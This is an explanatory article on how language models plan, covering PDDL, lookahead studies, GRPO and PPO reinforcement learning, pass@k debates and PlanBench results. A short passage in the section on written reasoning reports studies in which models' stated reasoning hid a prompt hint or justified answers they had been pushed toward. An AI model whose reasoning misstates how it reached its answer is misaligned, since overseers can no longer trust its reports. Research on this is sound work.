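# How language models became able to plan, and how people came to give them goals instead of steps

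## Goals, actions and plans: the background

In artificial intelligence, planning means finding a sequence of actions that leads from the present situation to a stated goal. Since the early 1970s, researchers have built search programs to do this, but those programs need the problem written in a formal notation. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, accept a problem in ordinary words, but for years they planned unreliably. Since late 2024, developers have trained them to reason in writing before they answer, and they have become much better at working out long sequences of actions. Over the same period, the advice on how to instruct them has changed. It used to be common to spell out the steps, but companies now tell users to describe the result they want and let the model work out how to reach it.

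### Models, prompts and agents

A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text how to continue a text it receives. It writes one token at a time; a token is a piece of text about as long as a short word. The prompt is the text that a person or another program gives the model, such as a question, instructions, a document to work on, or a combination of these. The context window is the limit on how much text the model can take into account at once, and it never has enough room for everything that has to fit inside. *Harness Engineering*, Schafer's glossary of agent terms, lists these contents as the user's request, the earlier turns of the conversation, descriptions of the tools the model may use, the results those tools have returned, and whatever else the job needs.

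A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate reasoning before it answers or acts. The pieces of text that make up this reasoning are called reasoning tokens. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a riddle about something dark in the morning light that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without reasoning answers "a sugar cube" and then explains that a white cube looks dark once it is in the coffee. A reasoning model proposes a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, compares them with the lines of the riddle, and settles on the coffee bean. The extra text lets the model reject a bad candidate before it answers. This is useful in planning, where a first step can look fine but not lead to the goal.

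A language model on its own only produces text. An agent is a language model that acts through tools in a loop, seeing the result of each action before choosing the next. The tools might be a web browser, a file editor or a program that runs code. The harness is the software around the model that runs its tools, keeps its notes and controls when the model runs again. Hugging Face, in *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right*, uses "scaffolding" for the standing instructions and tool descriptions and "harness" for the loop, while Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, treats the two words as synonyms in *Demystifying evals for AI agents*. The harness has become more important as AI systems have moved from single answers to longer-running work, according to United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026). Testing an agent means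 testing the model and the harness together, as Anthropic points out, so a better score may come from either.

### The parts of a planning problem

Classical planning is the simplest kind of planning and the one researchers have studied longest. It assumes one agent, actions whose effects are certain, and a world that the agent can observe completely (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*, 2025). A classical planning problem has a starting state, a set of actions and a goal. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the agent can perform it, and effects, which are the changes it makes. A plan is a sequence of actions that turns the starting state into one where the goal holds.

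Suppose a truck and a package are both in Paris, and the package has to get to London. Three kinds of action are available: loading a package into a truck, driving a truck between two places that a route connects, and unloading. Researchers usually write such problems in the Planning Domain Definition Language, or PDDL, a formal notation that splits the description into two files. The domain file defines the actions and the relations they change, and it serves for any delivery problem. The task file lists the objects in this particular problem, where they are at the start, and the goal. The loading action, simplified from the logistics domain that comes with the planning software PDDL4J, looks like this:

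```
(:action load
  :parameters   (?p - package ?t - truck ?c - place)
  :precondition (and (at ?p ?c) (at ?t ?c))
  :effect       (and (not (at ?p ?c)) (in ?p ?t)))
```

The top line names the action. Words that begin with a colon are part of PDDL, and whoever writes the domain chooses the rest.

The parameters are blanks to fill in. A question mark signals a variable, and the word after the hyphen gives its type, so this action takes a package, a truck and a place. One definition therefore covers every package and truck in the problem.

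The precondition for loading a package onto a truck is that both are in the same place. If the truck is in London and the package is in Paris, the package can't be loaded.

The effect removes the package from the place and puts it in the truck. Valmeekam, Marquez, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, call these two parts the delete effects and the add effects. The deletion is easy to overlook, but without it the package would be in the truck and still in Paris, and a second truck could load it too. Whatever the effect leaves out stays as it was, which is why the line contains nothing about the truck's location.

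Driving works the same way. Gerevini and Saetti's *IPC5 Domain* gives a version they wrote for a planning competition. Before driving, the truck must be at the first place and the two places must be connected. Afterwards, the truck is at the second place and no longer at the first. With these actions, a plan for the delivery takes three steps.

| Action | Where the truck is afterwards | Where the package is afterwards |
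|---|---|---|
| (start) | Paris | Paris |
| load the package in Paris | Paris | in the truck |
| drive from Paris to London | London | in the truck |
| unload the package in London | London | London |

The mathematical definition describes the same table. *GenePlan* (2026), a paper on producing plans with the help of language models, writes γ(s, a) for the state that results from performing action a in state s. A plan ⟨a₁, a₂, …, aₙ⟩ is valid if, starting from the initial state s₀,

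γ(… γ(γ(s₀, a₁), a₂) …, aₙ) ∈ S_g,

where S_g is the set of all states in which the goal holds. Read from the inside out, the formula is a replay: perform the first action, perform the second in whatever state results, and look at where the last one ends. If an action's preconditions fail anywhere along the way, there is no next state and the plan is invalid. Leave out the loading step and the truck still reaches London, but nobody can unload a package that is not in it. A plan of five hundred steps with one such gap fails just as completely as a plan of three.

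### Valid plans, shortest plans and classical planners

If we add a third place, Lille, with routes to both Paris and London, the truck can also go through Lille, which takes four actions. That plan is valid, and so is one in which the truck drives round all three cities ten times before delivering the package. The shortest plan still has three actions, because the package has to get into the truck, the truck has to move, and the package has to come out.

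A longer plan can cost less than a shorter one. Actions can have costs, and the cost of a plan is the sum of the costs of its actions. If the direct drive costs 500 euros, each leg through Lille costs 200, and loading and unloading cost 10 each, the three-step plan costs 520 euros and the four-step plan costs 420.

These distinctions affect what a test result means. Replaying a plan is enough to show that it is valid. Showing that it is the shortest, or the best by some other measure, requires ruling out every better plan, which is usually much more work. In Blocksworld, a standard puzzle about rearranging stacks of blocks, anyone can find a valid plan by putting every block on the table and then building the required stacks from the bottom up, but the shortest plan may be very hard to find. Corrêa and colleagues accept any valid plan as a solution, however long, a convention known as satisficing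 planning, and look at plan length separately.

A classical planner is a conventional search program that solves planning tasks written in a formal notation. It begins at the starting state, computes the state that each possible action would produce, and continues from those states until it reaches one that satisfies the goal. Then it returns the actions that led there. The delivery example with Lille has only twelve states, since the truck can be in three places and the package can be in any of those or in the truck. Three of the twelve satisfy the goal, one for each place where the truck might end up. A program can search all twelve instantly. With three trucks, ten packages and twenty places, the same counting gives more than 10¹⁷ states, which is far too many for blind search.

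Planners therefore estimate which states are closer to the goal and explore those first. LAMA, the planner that Corrêa and colleagues chose for comparison, uses landmarks, which are facts that every possible plan must make true at some point. In the example, "the package is in the truck" is a landmark, and reaching a state where it has come true counts as progress.

A planner is sound if every plan it returns is valid, and complete if it finds a plan whenever one exists, given enough time and memory. LAMA is sound. A language model that writes out a plan directly is neither sound nor complete, because it may return a plan that fails partway through or miss a plan that exists. To address the lack of soundness, Corrêa and colleagues checked every plan with VAL, a separate program that tests plans against the formal description. This check makes planning an unusually clean test for language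 models, because no human has to judge the answers.

A classical planner's weakness is that somebody has to write the PDDL. Every action, precondition and effect must be present and correct, and few people who just want to send a package would do this work. In *NL2Plan* (2024), a language model turns a short description in ordinary words into PDDL, and a classical planner then does the search. For instance, the model writes that the package is at the location, then turns that sentence into a formal condition. When such a system succeeds, the planner, rather than the language model, has found the sequence of actions.

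### Making a plan, carrying it out and revising it

People often say a system "can plan" when they mean it gets long jobs done. Getting a job done takes three abilities, and a system may have one without the others.

Making a plan, the ability described so far, means using the available actions to produce a sequence that would get from the current situation to the goal. Carrying it out means performing each step as intended, without skipping or repeating any or losing track of which comes next. A driver with a perfect plan can still forget to load the package. Revising it means noticing that the situation no longer matches the plan and finding another way, as when the direct route to London is closed and the truck has to turn towards Lille.

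Developers have sometimes used one model to plan a task and another to carry out the steps. OpenAI's guide *Reasoning best practices*, from the period of its o3 and o4-mini models, called its reasoning models "the planners" and its faster, cheaper models "the workhorses". It suggested having a reasoning model plan a multistep solution and assign the steps to the others. The division made commercial sense because carrying out an explicit, well-defined step takes less reasoning than choosing it.

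Errors in carrying out a plan can be hard to see from outside. In one guide, Anthropic gives the example of a flight-booking agent that finishes by saying the flight is booked, though success depends on whether a reservation exists in the database. Anthropic also warns there that mistakes can spread and compound over many turns, since each action changes the situation for the next one.

Bengio and colleagues reported that agents often lost track of their progress as tasks grew longer and dealt poorly with surprises. A pop-up advertisement on a website could derail an entire task. Their evidence dates from before December 2025, so it is a poor guide to the best current agents, but the pop-up illustrates the difference between making a plan and revising one. The agent may have made a good plan that didn't account for an advertisement, then failed to revise it when one appeared.

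Classical planning leaves this last ability out altogether. When effects are certain and everything is visible, a valid plan never needs revising. Corrêa and colleagues gave each model the whole problem in a single call, with no tools, and asked for the complete plan, so their test measures how well a model makes plans and nothing about how it would cope with a closed road. (There is some overlap with carrying a plan out, since a model that writes hundreds of correct steps has to keep track of the state as it goes.)

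Tests of agents have the opposite problem. An agent that starts on a bad route, notices, and tries another may deliver the package without having had a good plan. Success is usually what the user cares about, but it could result from good planning, few mistakes, quick recovery or a good harness.

### Steps, results and two claims

A procedural prompt lists the steps the model must follow: "Load the package in Paris, drive to Lille, drive on to London, unload it, and report after each step." A goal-directed prompt gives the desired result, the limits and a way to tell when the task is done, and leaves the steps to the model: "Get the package to the London office by Friday for under 600 euros, ask me before hiring another carrier, and stop when the office confirms that it has arrived."

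Like the goal-directed prompt, a PDDL task gives a goal and no steps. But the domain file also lists every permitted action and everything each action changes. The prompt about the London office has no such list, so the model has to rely on its general knowledge that a truck needs a ferry or a train to cross the Channel, and that the package should not be left on the pavement. Skill at formal puzzles may carry over only partly to such requests.

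The usual account of the last two years makes two claims that need different evidence. One is that better reasoning improves planning ability. Rising scores alone cannot establish this, because a newer model typically differs from an older one in its training data, and often in its size and harness, as well as in how it reasons. Comparisons that change only the reasoning provide stronger evidence, as do tests on tasks that are unlikely to have appeared in the training data.

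The other claim is that users now state results and leave the steps to the model. Published advice encourages this. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* recommends that developers "describe the destination rather than every step", and its later guide, *Using GPT-6.2*, tells them to specify the outcome and which decisions need the user's input. The Decoder, in *OpenAI's new prompting guide tells users to stop overthinking*, reports similar advice for ordinary ChatGPT users, who are told to start small, say what they want, and add rules only where needed. These sources show what a company recommends. Finding out whether people follow the advice takes records of actual use, including how often someone who has stated only a result then intervenes to correct how the model is pursuing it.

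## How training to reason makes a language model plan

A language model that answers immediately has to commit to the first step of a plan before it has written any of the others. If the direct road from Paris to London is closed and a truck has to go through Lille, the model must write "Lille" in the first driving instruction, although the reason for going there is in the next step. The model uses roughly the same computation for that word as for any other, because each token takes one pass through the same layers. Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues argued in 2024 that a system with constant time per token cannot be reasoning in a principled way on its own, an argument that Maar, Paperno and colleagues discuss in *What's the plan?* (2026). Writing out the reasoning gives the model more time, but it has to learn to use that time well, and ordinary training on text doesn't reliably teach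 this.

### A planning task that next-token training misses

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, designed a task that requires looking ahead and very little else. It uses what they called "path-star" graphs, in which several arms of equal length run outwards from a central node and never branch. The model receives all the links in random order, the central node and a goal at the end of one arm, and has to write the path from the centre to the goal.

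Suppose the centre is node 7 and the arms are 7 → 12 → 31, 7 → 45 → 8 and 7 → 60 → 23. If the goal is 8, the answer is 7, 45, 8. A person would work backwards from the goal, tracing 8 to 45 and 45 to 7. Working forwards is harder because nothing about node 45 on its own distinguishes it from 12 or 60.

The trouble comes from teacher-forcing, the usual method of training, in which the model learns to predict each token of the correct answer given all the correct tokens before it. When it predicts the 8, the 45 is already there, so it only needs to find the link that starts at 45. On longer arms, the same lookup works for every node after the first. Bachmann and Nagarajan named this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues.

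The lookup leaves one hard token, the first node after the centre. To predict it correctly, the model must internally trace the whole arm back from the goal, and one wrong link spoils the result. Learning only part of the method therefore doesn't improve the prediction. If each of five steps could use any of ten operations, only one combination in 100,000 would be right, and the others would do no better than guessing.

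Bachmann and Nagarajan trained several models on 200,000 such graphs, including a version of GPT-2 already trained on ordinary text and Mamba, a network with a different architecture. The models fitted the training examples perfectly. On new graphs of the same shape, they picked an arm at random, so with five arms they were right about a fifth of the time. When the experimenters supplied a random first node, the models almost always followed that arm to its end, whether or not it led to the goal.

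The same networks learned the task easily when they had to write the path backwards, from the goal to the centre. Some also learned it on the easier graphs when the experimenters hid the earlier answer tokens during training, though in most cases this made the task too hard to fit at all. So the networks could represent the solution, and the standard way of training them had steered them away from it. (Errors that accumulate over a long answer are a separate problem, since here the model goes wrong at the very first step.)

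Later work narrowed the claim. Frydenlund's *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* showed that models can learn the task with teacher-forcing in alternative settings. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) attributes the failure to excess supervision and gives several ways for ordinary language models to solve the task. Models can therefore learn lookahead from next-token training, but they may well learn a shortcut instead when one fits most of the answer.

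### Looking ahead without writing anything down

Training on ordinary text teaches a model some lookahead. In 2025, Anthropic examined how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers looked at the model's features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts, such as a particular word. They found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line. They had guessed that it composed word by word and found a rhyme when it reached the end.

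An active feature might have no effect on the output, so the researchers changed features to see whether the line changed. When they suppressed "rabbit", the line became "His hunger was a powerful habit". When they injected features for "rabbit" or "green" while the model wrote 25 sample poems, it ended its line on the injected word in 70% of cases, often with different words leading up to it. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. Their method may have missed some, or the model may not always plan.

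Tests on other models have had mixed results, partly because researchers disagree about what counts as planning. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, say a model is planning only if an internal representation causes a later word and shapes the words in between so that the later word fits. Their simplest example is the unfinished sentence "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model has to write "an" because "accountant" is coming. The smallest models in the Qwen-3 family always wrote "a". The model with 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a network learns) usually wrote "an", but did worse when Hanna and Ameisen switched off its "accountant" features.

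Couplets were harder for the same models. Changing the rhyme features at the end of the first line made the larger models switch to the new rhyme up to about 40% of the time, compared with a normal rhyming rate of about 60%. But the words leading up to the new rhyme suited it no better than the original words did, so the models represented a rhyme in advance without doing much to fit the rest of the line to it.

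Maar and colleagues credited language models with more planning, after testing 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They added a steering vector, a fixed adjustment to the model's internal activity, at the end of the first line. One model had continued a line about a bird's wing with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". Steered towards rhymes in "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". The researchers then removed the first line and the final word of the second, and had the model complete what was left. It produced the intended rhyme more often than chance, so the middle of the line had been leading up to that rhyme.

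In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025), Nainani, Watts and colleagues applied a stricter test to Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google. A feature passed only if suppressing it changed the next word, removed the planned word altogether and changed something in between. Given the carrot line, the model answered "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", and no feature passed. But the model did plan in some programming tasks. When it wrote code to sort pairs by their second element, a feature for the "1" that selects that element was active several tokens before the "1" was due. Without the feature, the model closed the bracket and the program failed its test.

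Some of the disagreement may come from where a model stores the rhyme. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) could read the coming rhyme from activity at the line break in the largest models of three families, up to 70 billion parameters. They then replaced that activity with activity from a poem with a different rhyme. Only Gemma-3-27B switched to the new rhyme, in up to 63% of samples. The other models kept drawing on the last word of the first line as they wrote. This works for rhyming, but it's closer to looking back at an instruction than to having planned how the line should end.

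Models can look ahead internally by roughly a handful of words, and this ability grows with model size. The newest models may well look further ahead, since most of these experiments used small open ones. But a delivery plan with hundreds of steps requires looking much further ahead than the word "rabbit" did, and for plans like that the models rely on writing out their reasoning.

### Reasoning as search

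Every token a model writes becomes part of the input for the tokens that follow, so reasoning tokens serve as working memory. Each one also brings another pass through the network. A model that writes a thousand reasoning tokens before answering has a thousand more passes to work on the problem.

On the path-star graph, a reasoning model can write "8 comes from 45, and 45 comes from 7" and then answer 7, 45, 8, which replaces the hard forward problem with the easy backward one. Bachmann and Nagarajan make nearly the same point when they say that the model needs the reversed path to produce the first token of their task, but doesn't get to write that path down first.

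Writing also lets a model abandon a bad start, as in the riddle about the coffee bean. In Countdown, a number puzzle that researchers often use for these experiments, the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, a reasoning model might write:

> 30 + 4 is 34, which is 2 too many, and 25 and 3 can't make 2. Start from the target instead. 32 is 8 × 4, so the other three numbers have to make 8. 30 − 25 is 5, and 5 + 3 is 8. That gives (30 − 25 + 3) × 4 = 32.

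The poor first choice costs one sentence.

This is a looser kind of search than a classical planner's. A planner keeps an exact record of the states it has reached, while a model relies on whatever it has written. The model can return to a dead end it has already tried, misstate where the truck is, or stop while a solution still exists. But it can use general knowledge to pick promising candidates.

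Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues connected this to the path-star task in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026). In Blocksworld, the table can stand for the central node and each tower for an arm. The formal description lists which block rests on which in scrambled order, so a model has to piece together the towers before it can tell which one contains the block it needs. With reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro found optimal plans for large versions of the puzzle, including when the researchers rewrote the puzzle as abstract operations on a graph, with no mention of blocks or tables. Its reasoning contained signs of step-by-step simulation, in which the model tracks the changing state. It is still unknown whether the network also holds some internal map of the towers.

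Comparing one model with its reasoning on and off gives some idea of how much the written reasoning contributes. *Thinking Models Solve Bigger Problems*, a review of developments in 2025, reports that Gemini 3 Flash scored 71 on a general index of benchmarks with reasoning and 55 without. It used about 22 times as many tokens with reasoning (160 million, compared with 7.4 million). The index covers much more than planning, but only the reasoning changed between the two tests.

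### Training on results

Early users got models to reason by adding "let's think step by step" to the prompt. Developers then trained models to reason this way without being told, mainly through reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. A program scores the model's attempts, and the training makes the successful ones more likely.

1. The training program selects a problem whose answer it can check, such as a Countdown puzzle or a piece of code with tests.
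2. The model writes several complete attempts, each with its own reasoning. Random choices among likely tokens make the attempts differ.
3. A checker gives each attempt a reward, 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it isn't.
4. The program compares each reward with those of the other attempts.
5. It adjusts the model's parameters so that the tokens in better attempts become more likely and those in worse attempts less likely. The next round uses fresh attempts from the changed model.

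Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, write the aim of training as maximising the expected reward. If a successful attempt earns 1 and a failed one earns 0, the expected reward is the share of attempts that succeed. Developers sometimes add a small reward for keeping the reasoning separate from the answer, but in this basic version nobody grades the reasoning itself.

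A popular way of making the comparison in step 4 is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. For each attempt it calculates an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose two of eight attempts succeed. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each success gets a weight of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each failure gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. The two successes have the same total weight as the six failures, with the opposite sign.

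| Successes out of 8 | Advantage of a success | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to score | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none to score |

The formula pushes the model strongly toward a rare success and away from a rare failure. When all eight attempts have the same result, every reward equals the mean, and the formula gives zero divided by zero. Training programs treat this as zero, so the model learns nothing from that problem.

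An older method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), estimates the advantage with a second network instead of a group average. It also limits how far a single update can go. If ρ is a token's new probability divided by its old one, and A is the advantage, PPO maximises the average of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A),

where "clip" holds ρ between the two limits. With ε = 0.2, a token in a successful attempt that started at a probability of 0.10 earns nothing more once it passes 0.12. This prevents a few lucky attempts from changing the model too much at once. GRPO uses the same kind of limit.

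The basic version of GRPO assigns credit crudely, giving every token in a successful attempt the same advantage, including tokens in wrong turns. Over many problems, the credit for useless steps should average out because they also appear in failed attempts, while helpful steps appear more often in successful ones.

A model trained on its own attempts also no longer sees the correct answer as it writes. On a path-star graph, choosing the wrong first node would lead to a failed attempt, whereas teacher-forcing supplies the correct node whatever the model predicted. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that this may put more pressure on models to plan, though they didn't test it.

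### The habits behind successful attempts

The same training helps some models far more than others. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) compared two models of about the same size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown. Both started at a similarly low level, but after 250 steps of training with PPO, Qwen got about 60% correct and Llama got 30%. Qwen's answers had become much longer and more accurate around step 30.

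The researchers looked for four habits in the text. The Countdown example above has a short instance of each.

- **Setting subgoals** means naming an intermediate target, such as "the other three numbers have to make 8".
- **Working backwards** means reasoning from the goal towards what is available, as in "32 is 8 × 4".
- **Checking** means comparing a result with what the problem requires.
- **Backtracking** means giving up a failed line and trying another.

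Qwen showed all four habits more often than Llama before the reinforcement learning, and its improvement coincided with a rise in checking and backtracking. To test whether the habits caused the improvement, the researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write Countdown solutions that displayed particular combinations of them, then briefly trained Llama on these examples before the reinforcement learning. Llama then improved at least as much as Qwen.

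Extra length alone didn't help. Llama stayed at about 30–35% when the examples contained either no reasoning or a string of placeholder tokens as long as the real reasoning. Surprisingly, examples that showed the right habits but reached wrong answers worked as well as correct ones. Llama also caught up with Qwen when the researchers trained it on mathematical web text rich in these habits, rewritten as questions, thoughts and answers, so the habits don't have to come from worked Countdown puzzles.

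When the examples contained all four habits, reinforcement learning strengthened checking and backtracking but weakened subgoals and working backwards, the two that look most like planning. That makes it harder to describe the training as learning to plan. Countdown may not need those two habits much, since it uses few numbers and a wrong guess wastes little work. Each of the two survived when the examples paired it with backtracking alone. Gandhi and colleagues expect the useful mixture to vary with the task, and results from a single number puzzle can't show which mixture would suit a long delivery.

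Developers have adopted the four habits as categories. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026), a report on a model trained with reinforcement learning, uses them to classify individual reasoning steps. Under its fairly strict definitions, moving on to the next calculation doesn't count as backtracking unless the model reverses course.

### From puzzles to long tasks with tools

The same method can train an agent. Each attempt is then a full run, containing everything the model writes, including its tool calls, and the results the tools return. The reward comes at the end, for instance if the finished program passes its tests. Training only needs to adjust the probabilities of the tokens the model wrote, not those in the tools' results. This gives the model practice in making, carrying out and revising plans. If a search returns nothing, for example, the attempts that succeed and are rewarded will be the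 ones that tried something else.

*Thinking Models Solve Bigger Problems* reports modest gains in early systems from 2025. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 17.7% on a difficult test across 100 fields when it could use tools, more than 3 points higher than without them. Rewarding ThinkAct, a robot-control model, for reaching a goal position gave it roughly an 8% advantage over models that didn't reason.

Training is harder when the runs are long. A run of two hundred actions may yield a single 0 or 1, which gives very little information about which action made the difference. The model also learns nothing from a group of eight long runs if they all fail. This happens about 43% of the time when each run has a 10% chance of success, and about 92% of the time when the chance is 1%.

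One answer is a curriculum, which starts with problems the model can sometimes solve and makes them harder as it improves. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that standard training can't effectively get past the limits of the original model, because the problems just beyond those limits never produce a success to reinforce, but that a curriculum can move the limits. Researchers had been debating for more than a year whether anything could move them.

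### Whether training creates the ability or draws it out

Yue and colleagues started that argument with a measure called pass@k. A model passes a problem at k if at least one of k attempts is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, and pass@256 shows whether the model can find the answer at all in 256 tries.

Researchers compared language models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and questions about images. With only a few tries at each problem, the trained versions did better, as expected. With many tries, the original versions caught up and then overtook them. On one set of mathematics problems, a model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 tries per problem.

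A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose an untrained model solves each of two problems once in 200 attempts. Its pass@1 is 0.5%, and its pass@256, the chance of solving a given problem at least once in 256 attempts, is about 72%. Training raises the success rate on the first problem to 95% and happens to reduce the rate on the second to zero. Average pass@1 rises to 47.5%, but average pass@256 falls to about 50%.

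Some of the untrained models' successes could have been lucky guesses, since wrong reasoning sometimes leads to the right answer. The researchers therefore read the reasoning for the hardest problems that the models had solved in a standard set of school mathematics. The untrained model had produced at least one sound argument for 24 of the 25 it solved. The researchers concluded that the training makes good reasoning more frequent but does not add new kinds of reasoning. Training a model on the output of a stronger one did extend what it could solve.

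Other researchers replied that pass@k doesn't measure how models combine skills. This matters for planning, because the individual actions in a plan are usually familiar but their sequence is new. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) described each solution to the number puzzle Countdown as a tree of smaller calculations. After reinforcement learning, models solved puzzles with more numbers than they had trained on and used tree shapes they hadn't seen before. They learned shallow, balanced trees before deep, lopsided ones, and remained unreliable on some lopsided shapes.

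Three further studies examined what a model needs before it is trained to reason. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) used invented biographies to test whether a model could combine facts it had memorised with facts in its prompt. Models trained directly on examples of the combined task scored 90% on familiar facts and patterns but 18% on new ones. Reinforcement learning closed much of that gap, but only when the model had already mastered using each kind of fact separately.

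*Select and Improve* (2026) used problems that chained several calculations together, each using the result of the one before. Reinforcement learning taught a model that had already seen chains of two calculations to handle longer ones, but it didn't improve a model that knew every individual calculation and had never seen a chain. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) compared reinforcement learning on separate skills with reinforcement learning on combined tasks, in three families of models. Practice on the separate skills didn't teach the models to combine them, whereas practice on the combined tasks taught both the skills and how to combine them.

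Whether the model ever succeeds by chance may explain why the first two studies disagree. Training can reinforce an occasional correct answer to a combined problem, but if the model never gets one right, all the advantages are zero. This is my interpretation, and neither study establishes it.

The dispute is also partly about what counts as having an ability. If succeeding once in several hundred tries counts, much of the ability was there before the training. But someone who wants a package delivered needs the plan to work the first time, so the difference between a 0.5% and a 95% success rate is most of what matters to them. All these experiments used models far smaller than the leading ones, and Yue and colleagues suggested that larger-scale training and repeated interaction with an environment might overcome the limit. Their evidence is good for the short training runs they studied. I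 don't think it supports a general claim that reinforcement learning can't create new planning ability, and the later results on combining skills are evidence against it.

### Whether the written reasoning does the work

A model that writes more tokens takes more time, but this rebuts Kambhampati's argument about constant time per token only if the model uses the extra tokens to compute its answer. Kambhampati's group has also questioned whether it does, arguing that text which reads like reasoning need not describe how the model reached its answer.

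Several findings support the doubt. *Thinking Models Solve Bigger Problems* recounts that Anthropic found a hint in the prompt could lead a model to a particular answer while its written reasoning never mentioned the hint. Maar and colleagues cite similar work in which models pushed towards wrong answers wrote explanations that justified those answers. The same review describes a controversial paper from Apple, in which reasoning models failed at puzzles beyond a certain complexity even when given an algorithm for solving them. If the models had been following their written steps, the algorithm should have helped.

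The Apple result is weaker evidence than it looks. Following a given algorithm for hundreds of steps tests whether a model can carry out a plan rather than make one, and a single slip can make it fail. Bohnet and colleagues later found that Gemini 3 Pro solved very large block puzzles optimally, with reasoning that tracked the state of the puzzle. The hint experiments are harder to dismiss, but they test whether the written reasoning is a complete account of the model's thinking. The written reasoning may leave out most of that thinking and still be what the model used to reach its answer.

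In Gandhi and colleagues' experiments, placeholder tokens didn't help, so the improvement came from the content of the examples and not from length alone. Examples with wrong answers worked as well as examples with right ones. This shows that a model can pick up the habit of checking from someone else's failed attempt, but I think it goes too far to conclude that the content hardly matters. The wrong examples came before the reinforcement learning, which rewarded only correct answers, so the result doesn't show that a model can reach a good plan through false steps.

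A more direct test is to change one step in the middle of the reasoning and see whether the final plan changes with it. If a model writes that the truck is in Lille, and an experimenter changes this to London, a model that uses its notes should now plan from London. If the plan stays the same, it didn't depend on that line. The result could differ between lines and between stages of training. Early in training, Qwen wrote out its checks in Countdown, for example that a product was "too high". Later it tried one combination after another until one worked, and no longer wrote down its verdict on each.

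## Results on planning puzzles with checkable answers

A validator can replay a plan to check whether it works, however the model arrived at it. For several years, language models did so poorly on these checks that many planning researchers concluded they couldn't plan at all. Recent models have overturned that conclusion for most of the standard puzzles. But models have also failed some puzzles that look far easier, so results depend on the details of each test.

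### PlanBench and the verdict against language models

Valmeekam, Kambhampati and colleagues released PlanBench in 2023. In PlanBench, a model must write plans for small PDDL problems described in ordinary words. Its Blocksworld set has 600 problems with three to five blocks each, according to *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025).

PlanBench also contains obfuscated tasks, in which new names hide what the problem is about. Mystery Blocksworld renames the objects and relations but leaves the effects of every action as they were, as *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* (2026) explains. Some later tests use random strings as the new names. The action of loading a package onto a truck might then look like this:

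```
(:action vq7
  :parameters   (?p - xk2 ?t - zr9 ?c - jm4)
  :precondition (and (ud3 ?p ?c) (ud3 ?t ?c))
  :effect       (and (not (ud3 ?p ?c)) (wb6 ?p ?t)))
```

A classical planner searches this version exactly as it searches the original. A model that relied on knowing what trucks do would be lost.

*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) reports that language models' early plans often looked plausible but failed validation, especially once the names in the puzzles had changed. Asking the model to reason step by step helped in Blocksworld only when the prompt was written narrowly for that kind of problem. In a 2024 position paper, Kambhampati and colleagues argued that language models can't plan but can help with planning.

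OpenAI released its reasoning model o1 later that year. Kambhampati's group tested it and found a substantial improvement, though it remained unreliable on larger problems and on obfuscated ones. It also did badly at Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. *SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) reports a success rate of about 10–12% for o1-preview, the early release.

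PlanBench is now close to solved, at least for some models. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (December 2025, since updated), La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues tested Google's Gemini-3-flash on four PlanBench problem sets, including Mystery Blocksworld and an obfuscated logistics set. It scored between 97% and 99% on each, with no outside help.

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 7% to 49% on the same sets, which is surprising because the smaller, older GPT-5-mini averaged 77%. A low reasoning setting for GPT-5.4 could explain the result, but the description of the experiments doesn't include the settings. The scores are also imprecise because GPT-5-mini graded the answers by comparing them with reference solutions, without a validator. When it graded the same GPT-5.4 answers three times, the scores varied by 6 to 10 percentage points.

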